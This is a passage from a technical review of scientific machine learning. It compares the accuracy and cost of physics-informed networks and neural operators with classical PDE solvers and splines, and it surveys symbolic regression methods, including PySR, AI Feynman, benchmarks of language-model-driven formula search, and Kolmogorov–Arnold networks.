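| Problem | PirateNet, SOAP, FP32 | Minutes | Plain network, SOAP then SSBroyden, FP64 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
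| Heat | 2.6e-4 | 49 | 1.3e-8 | 7 |
| Burgers | 2.5e-5 | 42 | 8.6e-8 | 3 |
| Poisson | 4.8e-6 | 25 | 1.1e-7 | 5 |
| Wave | 2.8e-5 | 111 | 2.4e-7 | 5 |
| Allen–Cahn | 2.0e-5 | 297 | 9.2e-6 | 10 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 1.9e-4 | 88 | 2.3e-5 | 7 |
| Ginzburg–Landau | 4.8e-3 | 519 | 3.7e-3 | 18 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 4.5e-2 | 1,101 | 7.3e-3 | 70 |
| Rayleigh–Taylor | 8.8e-3 | 514 | 8.6e-3 | 70 |

The second set-up had the lower median relative L2 error on every problem and was much faster. To find out why, von Bargen and colleagues changed one part at a time. Double precision alone gave no measurable gain. Replacing PirateNet with the plain network, while still training with SOAP alone, usually increased the error. Adding the SSBroyden stage to the plain network in double precision then reduced the error by a factor of up to 17,000. The optimiser therefore accounts for the gain in accuracy,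 and the plain network already had enough capacity.

Von Bargen and colleagues treat double precision as a requirement of the quasi-Newton stage, not as an improvement in its own right. This helps reconcile their result with that of Xu and colleagues, who saw large gains from double precision when training with L-BFGS, also a quasi-Newton method. But DSGNAR reached errors between 4.8e-7 and 9.6e-7 on four problems in single precision, so second-order training doesn't always need double precision. A likely reason is that quasi-Newton methods subtract successive gradients, which loses digits when the gradients are nearly equal, whereas DSGNAR calculates the Jacobian directly.

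The benefit of adaptive sampling is less certain. *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers* credits it with reducing the error on Burgers' equation from 1.67e-7 to 1.51e-8. Von Bargen and colleagues object that this work combined its sampling rule with a particular weighting of the loss terms and did not test a rival rule with the same weighting. In their comparison, which used SOAP in single precision, plain random sampling did better than this rule on all four problems they highlight. The rule may still help with SSBroyden, which they did not use in that comparison.

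### Noise, size and harder flows

The PINN errors below 1e-10 all come from problems with one fully known equation, a smooth solution and no measured data. Each condition makes this accuracy easier to reach. A known equation lets the residuals approach zero, where Gauss–Newton works best. A modest network can represent a smooth solution, and without measurements, no noise limits the accuracy.

The networks are also small, and training larger ones with second-order methods takes a lot of memory or computing time. SSBroyden stores a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. In double precision, that takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 parameters and 8,000 gigabytes for a million. DSGNAR's matrix is smaller, but Webb and colleagues recommend a sketch whose width is between a third and a half of the number of parameters. With 250,000 parameters, even the narrowest sketch they recommend would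 make each SVD take about 9,000 times as long as in the Burgers run. A less accurate sketch would need less computation, and the cavity results suggest that it can still give three digits.

Fluid flow is the most important weakness for engineering. The Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, is 100 in the cavity problem but tens of millions for an airliner's wing, where the flow has very thin layers and turbulence. In the Rayleigh–Taylor problem, where a heavy fluid sinks through a lighter one, PINNeval's SSBroyden set-up had an error of 0.86%, barely better than the other set-up's 0.88%. In the same study, a better optimiser made the solution to the heat equation about 20,000 times more accurate. Results on simple equations therefore may not carry over to complicated flows.

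A surrogate usually has no residual to drive to zero, and the amount of data is the main limit. The surrogate for cladding temperature had 279 training runs. If its remainder had just two ripples along each of three inputs, Wang and Lai's rule of ten points per ripple would require $20^3$, or 8,000, runs for a second stage to fit them reliably.

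## Comparing a network with a classical solver

A classical solver may reach an error near 1e-16 sooner than a network does, so reaching that error is not enough to make a network the right tool. DSGNAR took almost six minutes on a powerful processor to solve Burgers' equation in one space dimension. An engineer choosing between the two methods has to compare how much computing each needs to reach the accuracy the decision requires, and many published comparisons get this wrong.

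### Making the comparison fair

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets two conditions for a fair comparison. The network and the classical solver must have equal accuracy or equal run time, and the solver must be an efficient one for the equation being solved.

Equal accuracy matters in a speed comparison because a classical solver can also run faster, with less accuracy, on a coarser grid. Developers often train a network on very accurate solutions and then compare its speed with the time the solver took to produce them. McGreivy and Hakim point out that, compared this way, a solver on a coarse grid can be orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid.

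*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes for Darcy flow, the slow seepage of fluid through porous rock. The task is to compute the pressure everywhere in the rock from a map of its permeability. The network was a Fourier neural operator (FNO), a common neural operator that processes fields partly as sums of waves. The classical solver used multigrid, which speeds up the calculation by also working on coarser grids.

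At equal accuracy, the network was slightly slower than the solver. After training on 500 solutions, the network had an error of about 1% and took 9.5 milliseconds on a 512 × 512 grid. The solver is at least that accurate on a 64 × 64 grid, where it takes 8.9 milliseconds. The network was 46 times faster when both ran on the 512 × 512 grid, where the solver took 437 milliseconds, but that comparison does not match their accuracy.

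The choice of classical solver can matter just as much. Kochkov and colleagues reported that their learned solver for two-dimensional flow ran up to 80 times faster than a finite-volume method, which tracks what flows in and out of each grid cell. McGreivy and Hakim tried a pseudo-spectral method, which represents the flow as a sum of waves and suits this problem well. It was more than 80 times faster than the finite-volume method, and so slightly faster than the learned solver.

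McGreivy and Hakim also advise caution with general-purpose software, which gives up speed so that it can handle many equations, while a network specialises in one. They want developers to justify their choice of hardware, since networks gain more from graphics processors (GPUs) than many classical methods do. And they recommend reporting the break-even point, the number of uses at which a network has repaid its cost:

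$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{solver}} - t_{\text{network}}}.$$

A network saves time overall only after enough uses to make up for the time spent generating the training data and training the network. That number of uses is the time spent divided by the time the network saves per use, compared with a classical solver at equal accuracy.

Huang and colleagues apply this to the paper that introduced the FNO. The network took 0.005 seconds per case and the solver 2.2 seconds, a speedup of 440. Generating data and training took about 12 hours, so the network saved time overall only after about 20,000 cases. The paper's main application needed 30,000, which took 12 hours with the network, including data generation and training, and just over 18 with the solver, an overall speedup of 1.5.

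Even that comparison may favor the network too much, because the solver was more accurate. When McGreivy and Hakim compared the two methods at equal accuracy on a similar flow problem, the FNO on a GPU was only seven times faster than an efficient solver on a laptop. At that ratio, the solver here would take 0.035 seconds per case and finish all 30,000 in 18 minutes. The network would then save time overall only after about 1.4 million cases.

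Each training solution takes at least one run of the solver to produce, and each use of the network saves at most one run. A network trained on 1,000 new solutions therefore cannot save as much computation as its training required before its 1,000th use, however fast it is. The same limit applied to the reactor surrogate, since 600 direct runs gave a better answer to a single question than the network did.

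### How common weak comparisons are

To find out how often researchers break these rules, McGreivy and Hakim searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They went through the publication lists of 258 researchers and the papers citing two well-known articles, up to April 2023. That gave 358 candidates, of which 82 qualified.

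Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of these 76, or 79%, had used a weak baseline, meaning a comparison at unequal accuracy or against an inefficient method. They judged the comparison doubtful in another two and fair in the remaining 14, which tended to report smaller gains.

They also repeated ten of the results with stronger baselines. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the network. The table shows five of the ten.

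| Learned method | Problem | Original result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 2D incompressible flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, another neural operator | 1D advection (transport by a steady flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Kochkov and colleagues' solver | 2D incompressible flow | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | 1D Burgers | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
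| Learned Poisson solver | 2D Poisson | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The 79% depends partly on judgement, because McGreivy and Hakim graded the papers themselves. They passed a paper when they were unsure, and they invited every paper's authors to correct mistakes. Of the 15 replies, which covered 23 papers, seven agreed, six disagreed and two added information. McGreivy and Hakim then changed six grades and one of the repeated results. The ten repeated results are stronger evidence than the grades, since anyone can run the published code.

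The review left out PINNs, on the grounds that they are already known to be slower than standard solvers when the equation and its conditions are fully specified. It also left out solid mechanics, weather, Darcy flow, inverse problems and very high-dimensional equations, so the 79% should not be applied to those areas.

McGreivy and Hakim then looked for missing negative results. Among 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. They also read 60 papers on PINNs for fluid problems. All had used a standard solver to produce reference solutions, so the researchers who ran these studies must have seen that it was faster than the PINN. Only seven gave the relative speed.

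They report that 80% of the 76 papers claiming a speedup gave the speed in the abstract, compared with 8% of the PINN papers. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a paper had to report speed somewhere to be among the 76. Of the seven PINN papers that reported speed, five did so in the abstract, a similar share. The 53 PINN papers that left the speed out are better evidence of under-reporting.

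Later work supports the main finding. The review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) accepts it and attributes weak baselines partly to authors from outside fluid mechanics who don't know the best numerical methods. Huang and colleagues re-ran a published neural operator with its original code and found mean squared errors 1.8 to 40 times the reported values on every non-trivial case. Training took as much time as 5.7 million classical solves. The number is this large because the test problem was small and each solve took only about four milliseconds. But their own FNO had 0.6 to 0.7 times the error originally published for Darcy flow, so published errors can also be too high.

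### How dimension changes the choice

The number of inputs largely determines which method gains accuracy fastest. Suppose a method divides each of $d$ input directions into pieces of length $h$ and fits a polynomial of degree $n$ in each cell. The number of parameters $N$ grows as $h^{-d}$, and for a smooth function the error falls as $h^{n+1}$. Combining the two gives

$$\text{error} \propto N^{-(n+1)/d}.$$

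For linear interpolation, $n = 1$ and the error falls as $N^{-2/d}$. Michaud and colleagues tested linear interpolation and higher-degree splines (smoothly joined polynomials) on formulas from physics and found that the errors of both closely followed these rates.

On formulas with many inputs, the error of a ReLU network often fell as $N^{-2/d^*}$, faster than the $N^{-2/d}$ one might expect given that the network is also made of linear pieces. Here $d^*$ is the largest number of inputs to any single step of the formula. To compute $x_1x_2x_3$, for example, one can multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiply the result by $x_3$. Each step has two inputs, so $d^* = 2$ although $d = 3$. Michaud and colleagues also built networks with these steps fixed in advance. Those networks improved at a similar rate and were slightly more accurate, which suggests that the ordinary networks had learned much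 of the same structure.

The next table shows what the rates imply for a tenfold lower error.

| Method | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 6 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 10 times the parameters | 32 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
| Cubic splines | 3.2 times | 5.6 times | 32 times | 316 times |
| ReLU network with $d^* = 2$ | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

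The table overstates how well cubic splines perform in ten dimensions. They need at least four coefficients in each direction, or about a million in total before any refinement. The table also overstates the network's rate of improvement, which held only for smaller networks because imperfect training slowed the improvement in larger ones. With one or two inputs, linear interpolation was more accurate than ReLU networks.

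Michaud and colleagues therefore recommend splines for one or two inputs, provided there are enough data, and networks for three or more. These are inputs to the fitted function, so a surrogate with ten design parameters counts as ten-dimensional even if it describes a flat plate. Networks may still be imprecise when there are many inputs. Second-order training and boosting reduced the error to about 1e-14 for functions of one variable, but only to 1e-4 for a formula with six.

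### Networks and splines in the same method

A PINN differs from a classical solver in several ways, so it is hard to tell whether the network itself limits its accuracy. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (Duvigneau, 2026) keeps the physics-informed loss but replaces the network with B-splines, which are piecewise polynomials whose coefficients each affect only a small part of the domain.

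Duvigneau used four problems with exact solutions: Poisson's equation, Burgers' equation with a moving front, a steady viscous flow, and a compressible flow between two cylinders. Duvigneau tested 20 network shapes with up to about 17,000 parameters, training each from five random starts. Training used 2,000 steps of Adam, then BFGS until the loss stopped falling. The table gives root-mean-square errors, averaged over the five starts for the networks. The splines are of degree 6.

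| Problem | Network, about 1,200 parameters | Spline, 1,300 to 1,800 parameters | Most accurate network | Most accurate spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2.6e-4 | 2.6e-7 | 6.3e-5 | 3.8e-9 |
| Burgers | 1.9e-4 | 3.7e-2 | 9.2e-5 | 1.0e-5 |
| Viscous flow | 2.3e-4 | 7.3e-6 | 5.5e-5 | 1.4e-9 |
| Compressible flow | 7.2e-5 | 1.2e-8 | 5.3e-5 | 3.0e-10 |

The spline errors mostly fell at the rates theory predicts, which are $h^p$ for even degree $p$ and $h^{p-1}$ for odd $p$. Doubling the number of coefficients in each direction therefore cuts the error of a degree-6 spline by a factor of about 64. The network errors levelled off near 1e-4 and followed no clear rate.

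Burgers' equation is the exception at small sizes, where the network was almost 200 times more accurate than the spline. The spline spreads its coefficients evenly, so few lie near the steep front, while the network can concentrate its parameters there. The spline was more accurate than the networks only when it had about 17,000 coefficients or more.

The two methods also differed in ways unrelated to the choice between network and spline. The networks ran in single precision and the splines in double. When Duvigneau repeated the Poisson test with the networks in double precision, their best average error fell about tenfold, to 5.7e-6, still 1,500 times the spline's. Changing the collocation points made almost no difference.

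Differences in how the two methods handled boundary conditions may have contributed more to the gap, though Duvigneau did not test this separately. The splines mostly matched the boundary conditions before training began, while the networks had to learn them through extra terms in the loss. On Poisson's equation, the network's error was concentrated at the boundary.

Duvigneau attributes the plateau to training, and DSGNAR's error of 4.5e-14 on a different Poisson problem supports that view. The study is best read as a test of PINNs trained with common methods, but it still matters to engineers because they usually use those methods. Different random starts changed the root-mean-square error by a factor of two or three and the maximum error by a factor of up to ten, so a single training run is a poor guide to the worst case.

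Duvigneau measures computation only by the number of parameters, not by run time, because run time depends so much on hardware and code. But two methods with the same number of parameters can require different amounts of computation. With splines, the loss for Poisson's equation has a single minimum, and training reached a far lower loss in fewer steps than with a network. However, splines become impractical as inputs are added, because twenty coefficients per direction make 400 in two dimensions and about ten trillion in ten.

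### How accurate surrogates are

Surrogates and neural operators trained on solutions are much less accurate than the best PINNs. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) tested a modified FNO on three problems. The table combines their results with those of Huang and colleagues, and it shows errors from careful recent tests rather than the lowest errors on record.

| Problem | Training data | Relative error | Source |
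|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow, permeability 3 or 12 | 2,000 solutions | 0.44% to 0.60% | Huang and colleagues |
| Darcy flow, permeability 1 or 10 | 8,000 solutions | 0.47% | Huang and Stuart |
| Chaotic 2D flow, 30 steps | 200 simulations | about 1% | Huang and Stuart |
| Pressure on a car's surface | 4,000 designs | 12% | Huang and Stuart |

Other published results are similar. Huang and Stuart report that neural operators used alone have errors of 0.1% or more on Darcy problems and around 10% on DrivAerNet++, a public set of car designs.

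More training data helps a lot at first. In Huang and colleagues' test, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 solutions cut the error about eightfold, from around 5% to 0.6–0.8%. Doubling it to 2,000 cut the error by only about a quarter. Huang and Stuart continued to 8,000 solutions.

| Training solutions | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.92% |
| 2,000 | 0.68% |
| 4,000 | 0.56% |
| 8,000 | 0.49% |

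Over this range the error falls roughly as $N^{-0.30}$, where $N$ is now the number of solutions, but the last doubling reduced it by only 12%. A network with twice the width and more layers reached an error of 0.47%. Adding data and enlarging the network were therefore both yielding diminishing returns, and Huang and Stuart suspect that the resolution or the optimiser had become the limit.

The best architecture depends on the problem. Huang and colleagues compared published results for the FNO and the U-Net, a network first designed for images. The FNO was more accurate on all eleven tasks in one benchmark collection, on 43% of the tasks in another and on only 20% in a third. Designs such as DeepONet are known to handle moving fronts poorly because they build the answer by adding up a fixed set of learned shapes. DeepONet's errors on two such problems were 8.0% and 28.5%, compared with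 0.7% and 1.6% for the FNO. A developer should therefore test several designs on the actual problem rather than rely on a ranking.

Huang and Stuart also compared the networks' speed with that of good classical solvers. They did not count the time needed to produce data and train the networks, which favours the networks. At errors of roughly 1%, the network was about ten times faster on the chaotic flow, because it advances a whole unit of time in one step while the solver takes many small ones. On Darcy flow, the network did more arithmetic than multigrid but was still about ten times faster on a GPU, because its operations suit that hardware. At lower errors, the classical solvers were faster on all three problems.

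In the car tests, the flow solver OpenFOAM had an error of 12.1% after 31 minutes on 256 processor cores, almost the same as the network's. But the two figures don't show equal accuracy, because Huang and Stuart measured OpenFOAM's error against a longer run on the same grid and the network's error against the DrivAerNet++ data. The network also did much worse on some designs than on others. Its largest error was on a tall car with strong pressure changes over the hood, the sort of unusual shape a designer might want to check.

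### The cost of a tenfold lower error

Suppose a solver and a surrogate for a steady two-dimensional problem both have an error of 1%, and the user needs 0.1%.

For a second-order solver, the error is proportional to $h^2$ and the number of cells to $1/h^2$, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many cells, for example a 316 × 316 grid instead of a 100 × 100 one. With multigrid, the run time is roughly proportional to the number of cells, so it also rises about tenfold.

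Suppose a surrogate is trained on 1,000 solutions, each of which takes the solver one second to compute. If the surrogate's error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, reducing the error tenfold requires 100 times as many solutions. Each solution must also be more accurate, because errors in the training data carry over to the surrogate's predictions.

| | Error of 1% | Error of 0.1% | Increase |
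|---|---|---|---|
| Solver: grid cells | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| Solver: time per case | 1 second | 10 seconds | 10 times |
| Surrogate: training solutions | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 times |
| Surrogate: time to generate them | 17 minutes | 12 days | 1,000 times |

The more accurate surrogate must answer over 100,000 cases before it saves any time, even if training it costs nothing.

Real problems can require more or less work than these rates imply. In three dimensions, reducing the error tenfold would take 32 times as many cells, and about 100 times the work if the time step has to shrink with the grid. On Huang and Stuart's Darcy problem, sudden jumps in permeability lowered the solver's order to about 1.1, so the same reduction takes 66 times the work. On the chaotic flow, their fourth-order solver would need only about six times the work.

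The surrogate does worse than the example assumes. At the measured rate of $N^{-0.30}$, reducing the error tenfold would take about 2,150 times as much data, and the improvement is slowing, which suggests that even this would not be enough. A user who needs 0.1% error on such a problem should plan to use a classical solver, at least to finish the calculation.

### Where networks win

The case for using networks is strongest when people need many solutions to one family of problems and can accept errors of about 1% or more, as in design optimisation and studies of uncertain inputs. The next table gives the break-even points Huang and colleagues measured for Darcy flow on a 64 × 64 grid.

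| Training solutions | Network error, across all grids | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% to 6.0% | 5,600 |
| 500 | 0.9% to 1.2% | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.58% to 0.78% | 31,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.44% to 0.60% | 62,000 |

Training accounted for about 97% of the initial computing time, so already having the data would barely have lowered these numbers. The balance can be quite different for a slow simulation, because each solution takes longer to compute and each use of the network saves more time. With 1,000 training solutions on a finer 512 × 512 grid, the break-even point rose to about 920,000 uses, because the extra resolution slowed the network without making it more accurate, while the solver could stay on a coarse grid.

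Reduced basis methods are another classical alternative to networks for solving similar problems repeatedly. They store a set of solutions and approximate each new one as a combination of a few basic patterns. This can take less computation than a network when the solution depends smoothly on a few parameters. The approach works poorly for Darcy flow with jumps in permeability, where Huang and colleagues needed 125 to 335 patterns to match the FNO.

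Networks have the clearest advantage over classical solvers in high dimensions, where grids become too large to use. A grid with ten points along each of 100 dimensions would have $10^{100}$ points. Networks have solved some equations in hundreds of dimensions, although Huang and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the solution has sharp changes that need dense sampling.

The evidence is weaker for inverse problems, where the goal is to infer a cause from its effects, such as a material's stiffness from a few displacement readings. A PINN is easy to set up for these problems because it can treat the unknown stiffness as one more parameter to train. But McGreivy and Hakim say PINNs do not appear to outperform grid-based methods on them. Huang and colleagues add that a fair test should include adjoint methods, which efficiently compute how the mismatch between predictions and measurements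 depends on each unknown.

A classical solver can't be used without a usable equation, and in that case a network trained on measurements may be the best option. The alternatives are interpolation and splines, which Michaud and colleagues' results suggest are better for problems with one or two inputs.

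## Replacing the network with an exact formula

An engineer who has measurements but no equation can also use symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit formula that fits the data, such as $P = nRT/V$ for the pressure of a gas. A correct formula has no approximation error, so only rounding and errors in its constants limit its precision. The hard part is finding the correct formula and recognising that it is correct.

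### Evolving a formula

Most symbolic regression software stores a formula as an expression tree. Each node is an operator, a constant or an input, as *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains. For example, $mv^2/2$, written as $(m \times (v \times v))/2$, has seven nodes.

The number of possible trees grows exponentially with their size, so most programs evolve formulas instead of trying them all. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how the free package PySR does this:

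1. PySR creates 40 populations of 1,000 small random formulas.
2. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and usually selects the best.
3. It changes a copy of that formula, for example by replacing + with × or deleting a branch. Occasionally it swaps branches between two formulas instead.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, even if a younger one is worse. This helps to stop a population from settling on one form too early.
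5. After many such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas and fits their constants with BFGS.
6. Some of the best formulas move to other populations, and the cycle repeats.

Fitting the constants matters most for precision, because random changes would rarely get the sixth digit of a constant right. PySR simplifies only occasionally because a useless formula can be one change away from a good one. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ is always zero, but changing one $x$ to $y$ gives $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$.

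The user gets the most accurate formula found at each size. Those that no other formula beats on both simplicity and accuracy form the Pareto front. A good choice is usually at a corner, where the error has just dropped sharply and larger formulas reduce it only slightly. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) searched for the kinetic energy formula and found four candidates on the front. The corners were the classical $mv^2/2$ and Einstein's exact formula.

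### Using a network to simplify the search

Some programs use a neural network to break the problem into smaller ones. The best known is *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019). It first uses physical units to reduce the number of inputs, then tries polynomials and a brute-force search through short formulas. If these fail, it trains a network on the data. The network can estimate the output at any point, including the exact combinations of inputs that the next tests need.

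One test looks for symmetry. If adding the same amount to two inputs leaves the output unchanged, only their difference matters, and AI Feynman can replace both with a single input. Another test looks for separability, which means that the function is a product or sum of parts with no inputs in common. For a product, AI Feynman calculates

$$\Delta = \frac{\bigl|f(a,b)\,f(\bar a,\bar b) - f(a,\bar b)\,f(\bar a,b)\bigr|}{f_{\text{rms}}\,\bigl|f(\bar a,\bar b)\bigr|},$$

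where $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages, and $f_{\text{rms}}$ is the typical size of the output. If $f(a,b) = g(a)h(b)$, the two products in the numerator are equal and $\Delta$ is zero.

*A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) gives the example of heat flowing through a pipe wall, $2\pi\kappa L(T_1-T_2)/\ln(r_1/r_2)$. The temperatures appear only as a difference and the radii only as a ratio, so five inputs become three. The function then separates into two parts that are easy to find, one containing the length and temperature difference and the other containing the ratio of the radii.

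The network's precision limits these tests. Udrescu and Tegmark's networks had relative errors between 1e-3 and 1e-5, so $\Delta$ was never exactly zero. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore accepted any value below ten times the network's error. With an error of 1e-3, the threshold is 1%, and the test can miss an interaction that changes the output by less than that. The errors also carry over into the smaller problems. AI Feynman normally requires a formula found by brute force to fit to within 1e-5, but it has to relax this to ten times the network's error when the data come from the network.

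An imprecise network can also miss real structure. In the formula for the power of gravitational waves, a fifth-power term made the output vary so widely that the network failed the separability test. A brute-force search would then have taken about two years. Udrescu and Tegmark suggest reducing the network's error to about 1e-6. The training methods described earlier can reach that error with one or two inputs, but Michaud and colleagues fell well short of it with six.

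### A network and a formula outside their data

Kinetic energy also shows how differently networks and formulas behave outside the range of their data. If $\beta$ is an object's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, its kinetic energy divided by $mc^2$ is

$$K = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}} - 1.$$

In this example, the data are exact and cover speeds up to $\beta = 0.5$. The network has 100 ReLU neurons, with weights set by hand so that it interpolates linearly between exact values spaced 0.005 apart in $\beta$. The second column of the table gives the largest error within this range of speeds, as a share of the energy at $\beta = 0.5$. The other columns give relative errors at higher speeds.

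| Model | Up to 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 0.006% | −7.6% | −64% | −91% |
| Classical formula, $\beta^2/2$ | 19% | −28% | −69% | −92% |
| False formula, $\beta^2/(2-1.53\beta^2)$ | 0.09% | −0.6% | −18% | −68% |
| Right form, with $1.001\beta^2$ in place of $\beta^2$ | 0.12% | +0.1% | +0.4% | +3.0% |
| Exact formula | rounding only | rounding only | rounding only | rounding only |

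On test data from the training range, the network and even the false formula would be more accurate than the right form with a slightly wrong constant. Outside that range, the right form is much more accurate than both. A larger network would not fix this, because every ReLU network eventually continues in a straight line and every tanh network levels off, while the true energy grows without limit.

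On exact data, the error also helps to identify the right form. Adjusting the 1.53 in the false formula cannot reduce its largest error below about 0.05%. With the right form, refining the constant reduces the error until only rounding error is left. An error that stalls at three or four digits on clean data therefore suggests a wrong form, while a short formula with an error near 1e-15 is very probably right. However, a hundred noisy measurements, each off by about 1%, could not reliably distinguish the false formula from the exact one.

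Near the speed of light the problem is ill-conditioned, so an error of 0.1% in the constant becomes an error of 3% in the energy. Udrescu and colleagues reduce such errors by snapping, or trying the nearest whole number or simple fraction in place of a fitted constant. Snapping would turn 1.001 into 1, but it doesn't help with a constant such as a steel's stiffness, which has no simple exact value.

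Even the exact formula can lose digits when a computer evaluates it. For a satellite at 7.7 kilometres per second, $K$ is about 3.3e-10. The formula subtracts 1 from a number very close to 1, so it returns zero in single precision and is correct to only about six digits in double precision. The equivalent formula $\beta^2/\bigl(1-\beta^2+\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\bigr)$ avoids this subtraction.

### How often programs find the right formula

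Success rates depend heavily on which equations are tested. Udrescu and Tegmark used 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, with up to 100,000 noise-free data points each. AI Feynman solved all 100, and Eureqa, the leading commercial program, solved 71. But they had tuned AI Feynman on these equations. On 20 harder equations they had set aside, AI Feynman solved 18 and Eureqa solved 3. AI Feynman found only two thirds of the formulas in another set, made mostly of arbitrary combinations of functions, which lack the symmetries common in physics.

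SRBench became the standard benchmark for comparing symbolic regression methods. Its first edition had 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). Critics objected that it averaged over very different problems. They also objected that it sampled the Feynman equations unrealistically, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025).

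For the latest edition, described in *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods 30 times on each of 24 data sets. Twelve of these came from physics and astronomy, some with as few as six measurements. Only ITEA recovered an accepted law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to their pulsation period. No method was best on every data set. Most of the top methods on the other 12 data sets fitted constants with a separate optimiser, as PySR does.

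Many of the wrong formulas fitted very well. For Kepler's law, which relates a planet's distance $a$ from the Sun to its orbital period $P$ by $P \propto a^{3/2}$, the closest was

$$P = 1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78,$$

with both quantities rescaled. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a formula explains, was 1.00. But tanh levels off. Converted back to years using the mean and spread of the six planets Kepler knew, the formula never gives a period above about 40 years. Uranus takes 84.

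The benchmark made this law harder to find because Aldeia and colleagues shifted and rescaled all the data before the search, so the correct formula needed extra constants. In Cranmer's earlier test on nine historical laws in their original units, PySR recovered seven, including Kepler's, in all five runs. It never found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. Another method, DSR, also found seven laws, but most of them only in some runs. A network trained in advance on billions of artificial formulas found none. Cranmer developed PySR and judged the results by eye, so the test may favour PySR somewhat.

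### Searching with language models

A language model can suggest a formula from the description of a problem. A program then fits the constants and returns the errors so the model can revise the formula. Tests of this method can mislead because the model may simply remember textbook equations. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed *LLM-SRBench* to prevent this. In 111 of its 239 problems, they rearranged a Feynman equation to solve for a different variable. In the other 128, they added invented but plausible terms to known equations. The best systems found the right form in 31.5% of the rearranged problems and 28.1% of those with invented terms.

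Those systems used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, but newer search methods haven't clearly solved the benchmark. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports accuracies below 10% for every method it compared, although it used a different model to judge the answers. *L2G-SR* (2026) cites other recent methods, including SR-Scientist and A-SR, which use language models as agents to plan and run the search. The methods are hard to rank by their published scores because their tests used different models, budgets and judges.

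The best recent evidence on the models themselves is *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 language models on 118 problems from current research. In one test, the models chose which experiments to run in a simulator that followed a hidden variant of a published law. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the problems, but the average across all the models was about 12%. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, every model found the published form, but none found all the terms added in the hidden variant.

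In another test, the models searched for formulas that fit real data. On average, GPT-6's formulas fit about as well as the best published ones. But a good fit was a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one satisfied more of the scientific requirements only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

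The models were also poor at choosing among their own formulas. When GPT-5.4-mini chose from five of its formulas, 60% of the time it picked one that another formula beat on fit or validity and at least matched on the other measure. Engineers should therefore keep all the candidates and check them separately.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and others proposed in 2024, are a compromise between a network and a formula. Instead of fixed activations, a KAN has an adjustable curve on each connection, usually a spline, and its neurons only add. To multiply $x$ and $y$, for example, it can use

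$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)\right],$$

which needs only sums and functions of one variable. After training, the user can plot the curves, replace one that looks like a parabola with $ax^2+bx+c$, and refit the constants. Replacing every curve turns the KAN into a formula. Any splines that remain are as unreliable outside the data as an ordinary network.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are named after a theorem that any continuous function on a bounded domain can be written using only sums and one-variable functions. These one-variable functions can be extremely jagged, so the theorem does not guarantee that a small KAN with smooth splines will be accurate.

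Later tests also weakened the case for KANs. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared them with ordinary networks of similar size or computing needs. The ordinary networks generally did better, except at representing formulas. With splines as activations, they matched or beat the KANs at that too. Much of the KANs' advantage therefore seems to come from the splines, which also gave very accurate results in Duvigneau's tests. A KAN is still useful to someone who wants to inspect its curves and can turn them into a formula.

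### How the search fails

| Problem | Typical sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy data | Repeated runs give different formulas with similar errors | Repeat the search on separate halves of the data |
| Many inputs | The search runs out of time, or the formula omits an input | Vary the omitted input alone in new runs |
| No short formula exists | The error falls gradually as formulas get longer, with no corner | Compare with a spline or network |
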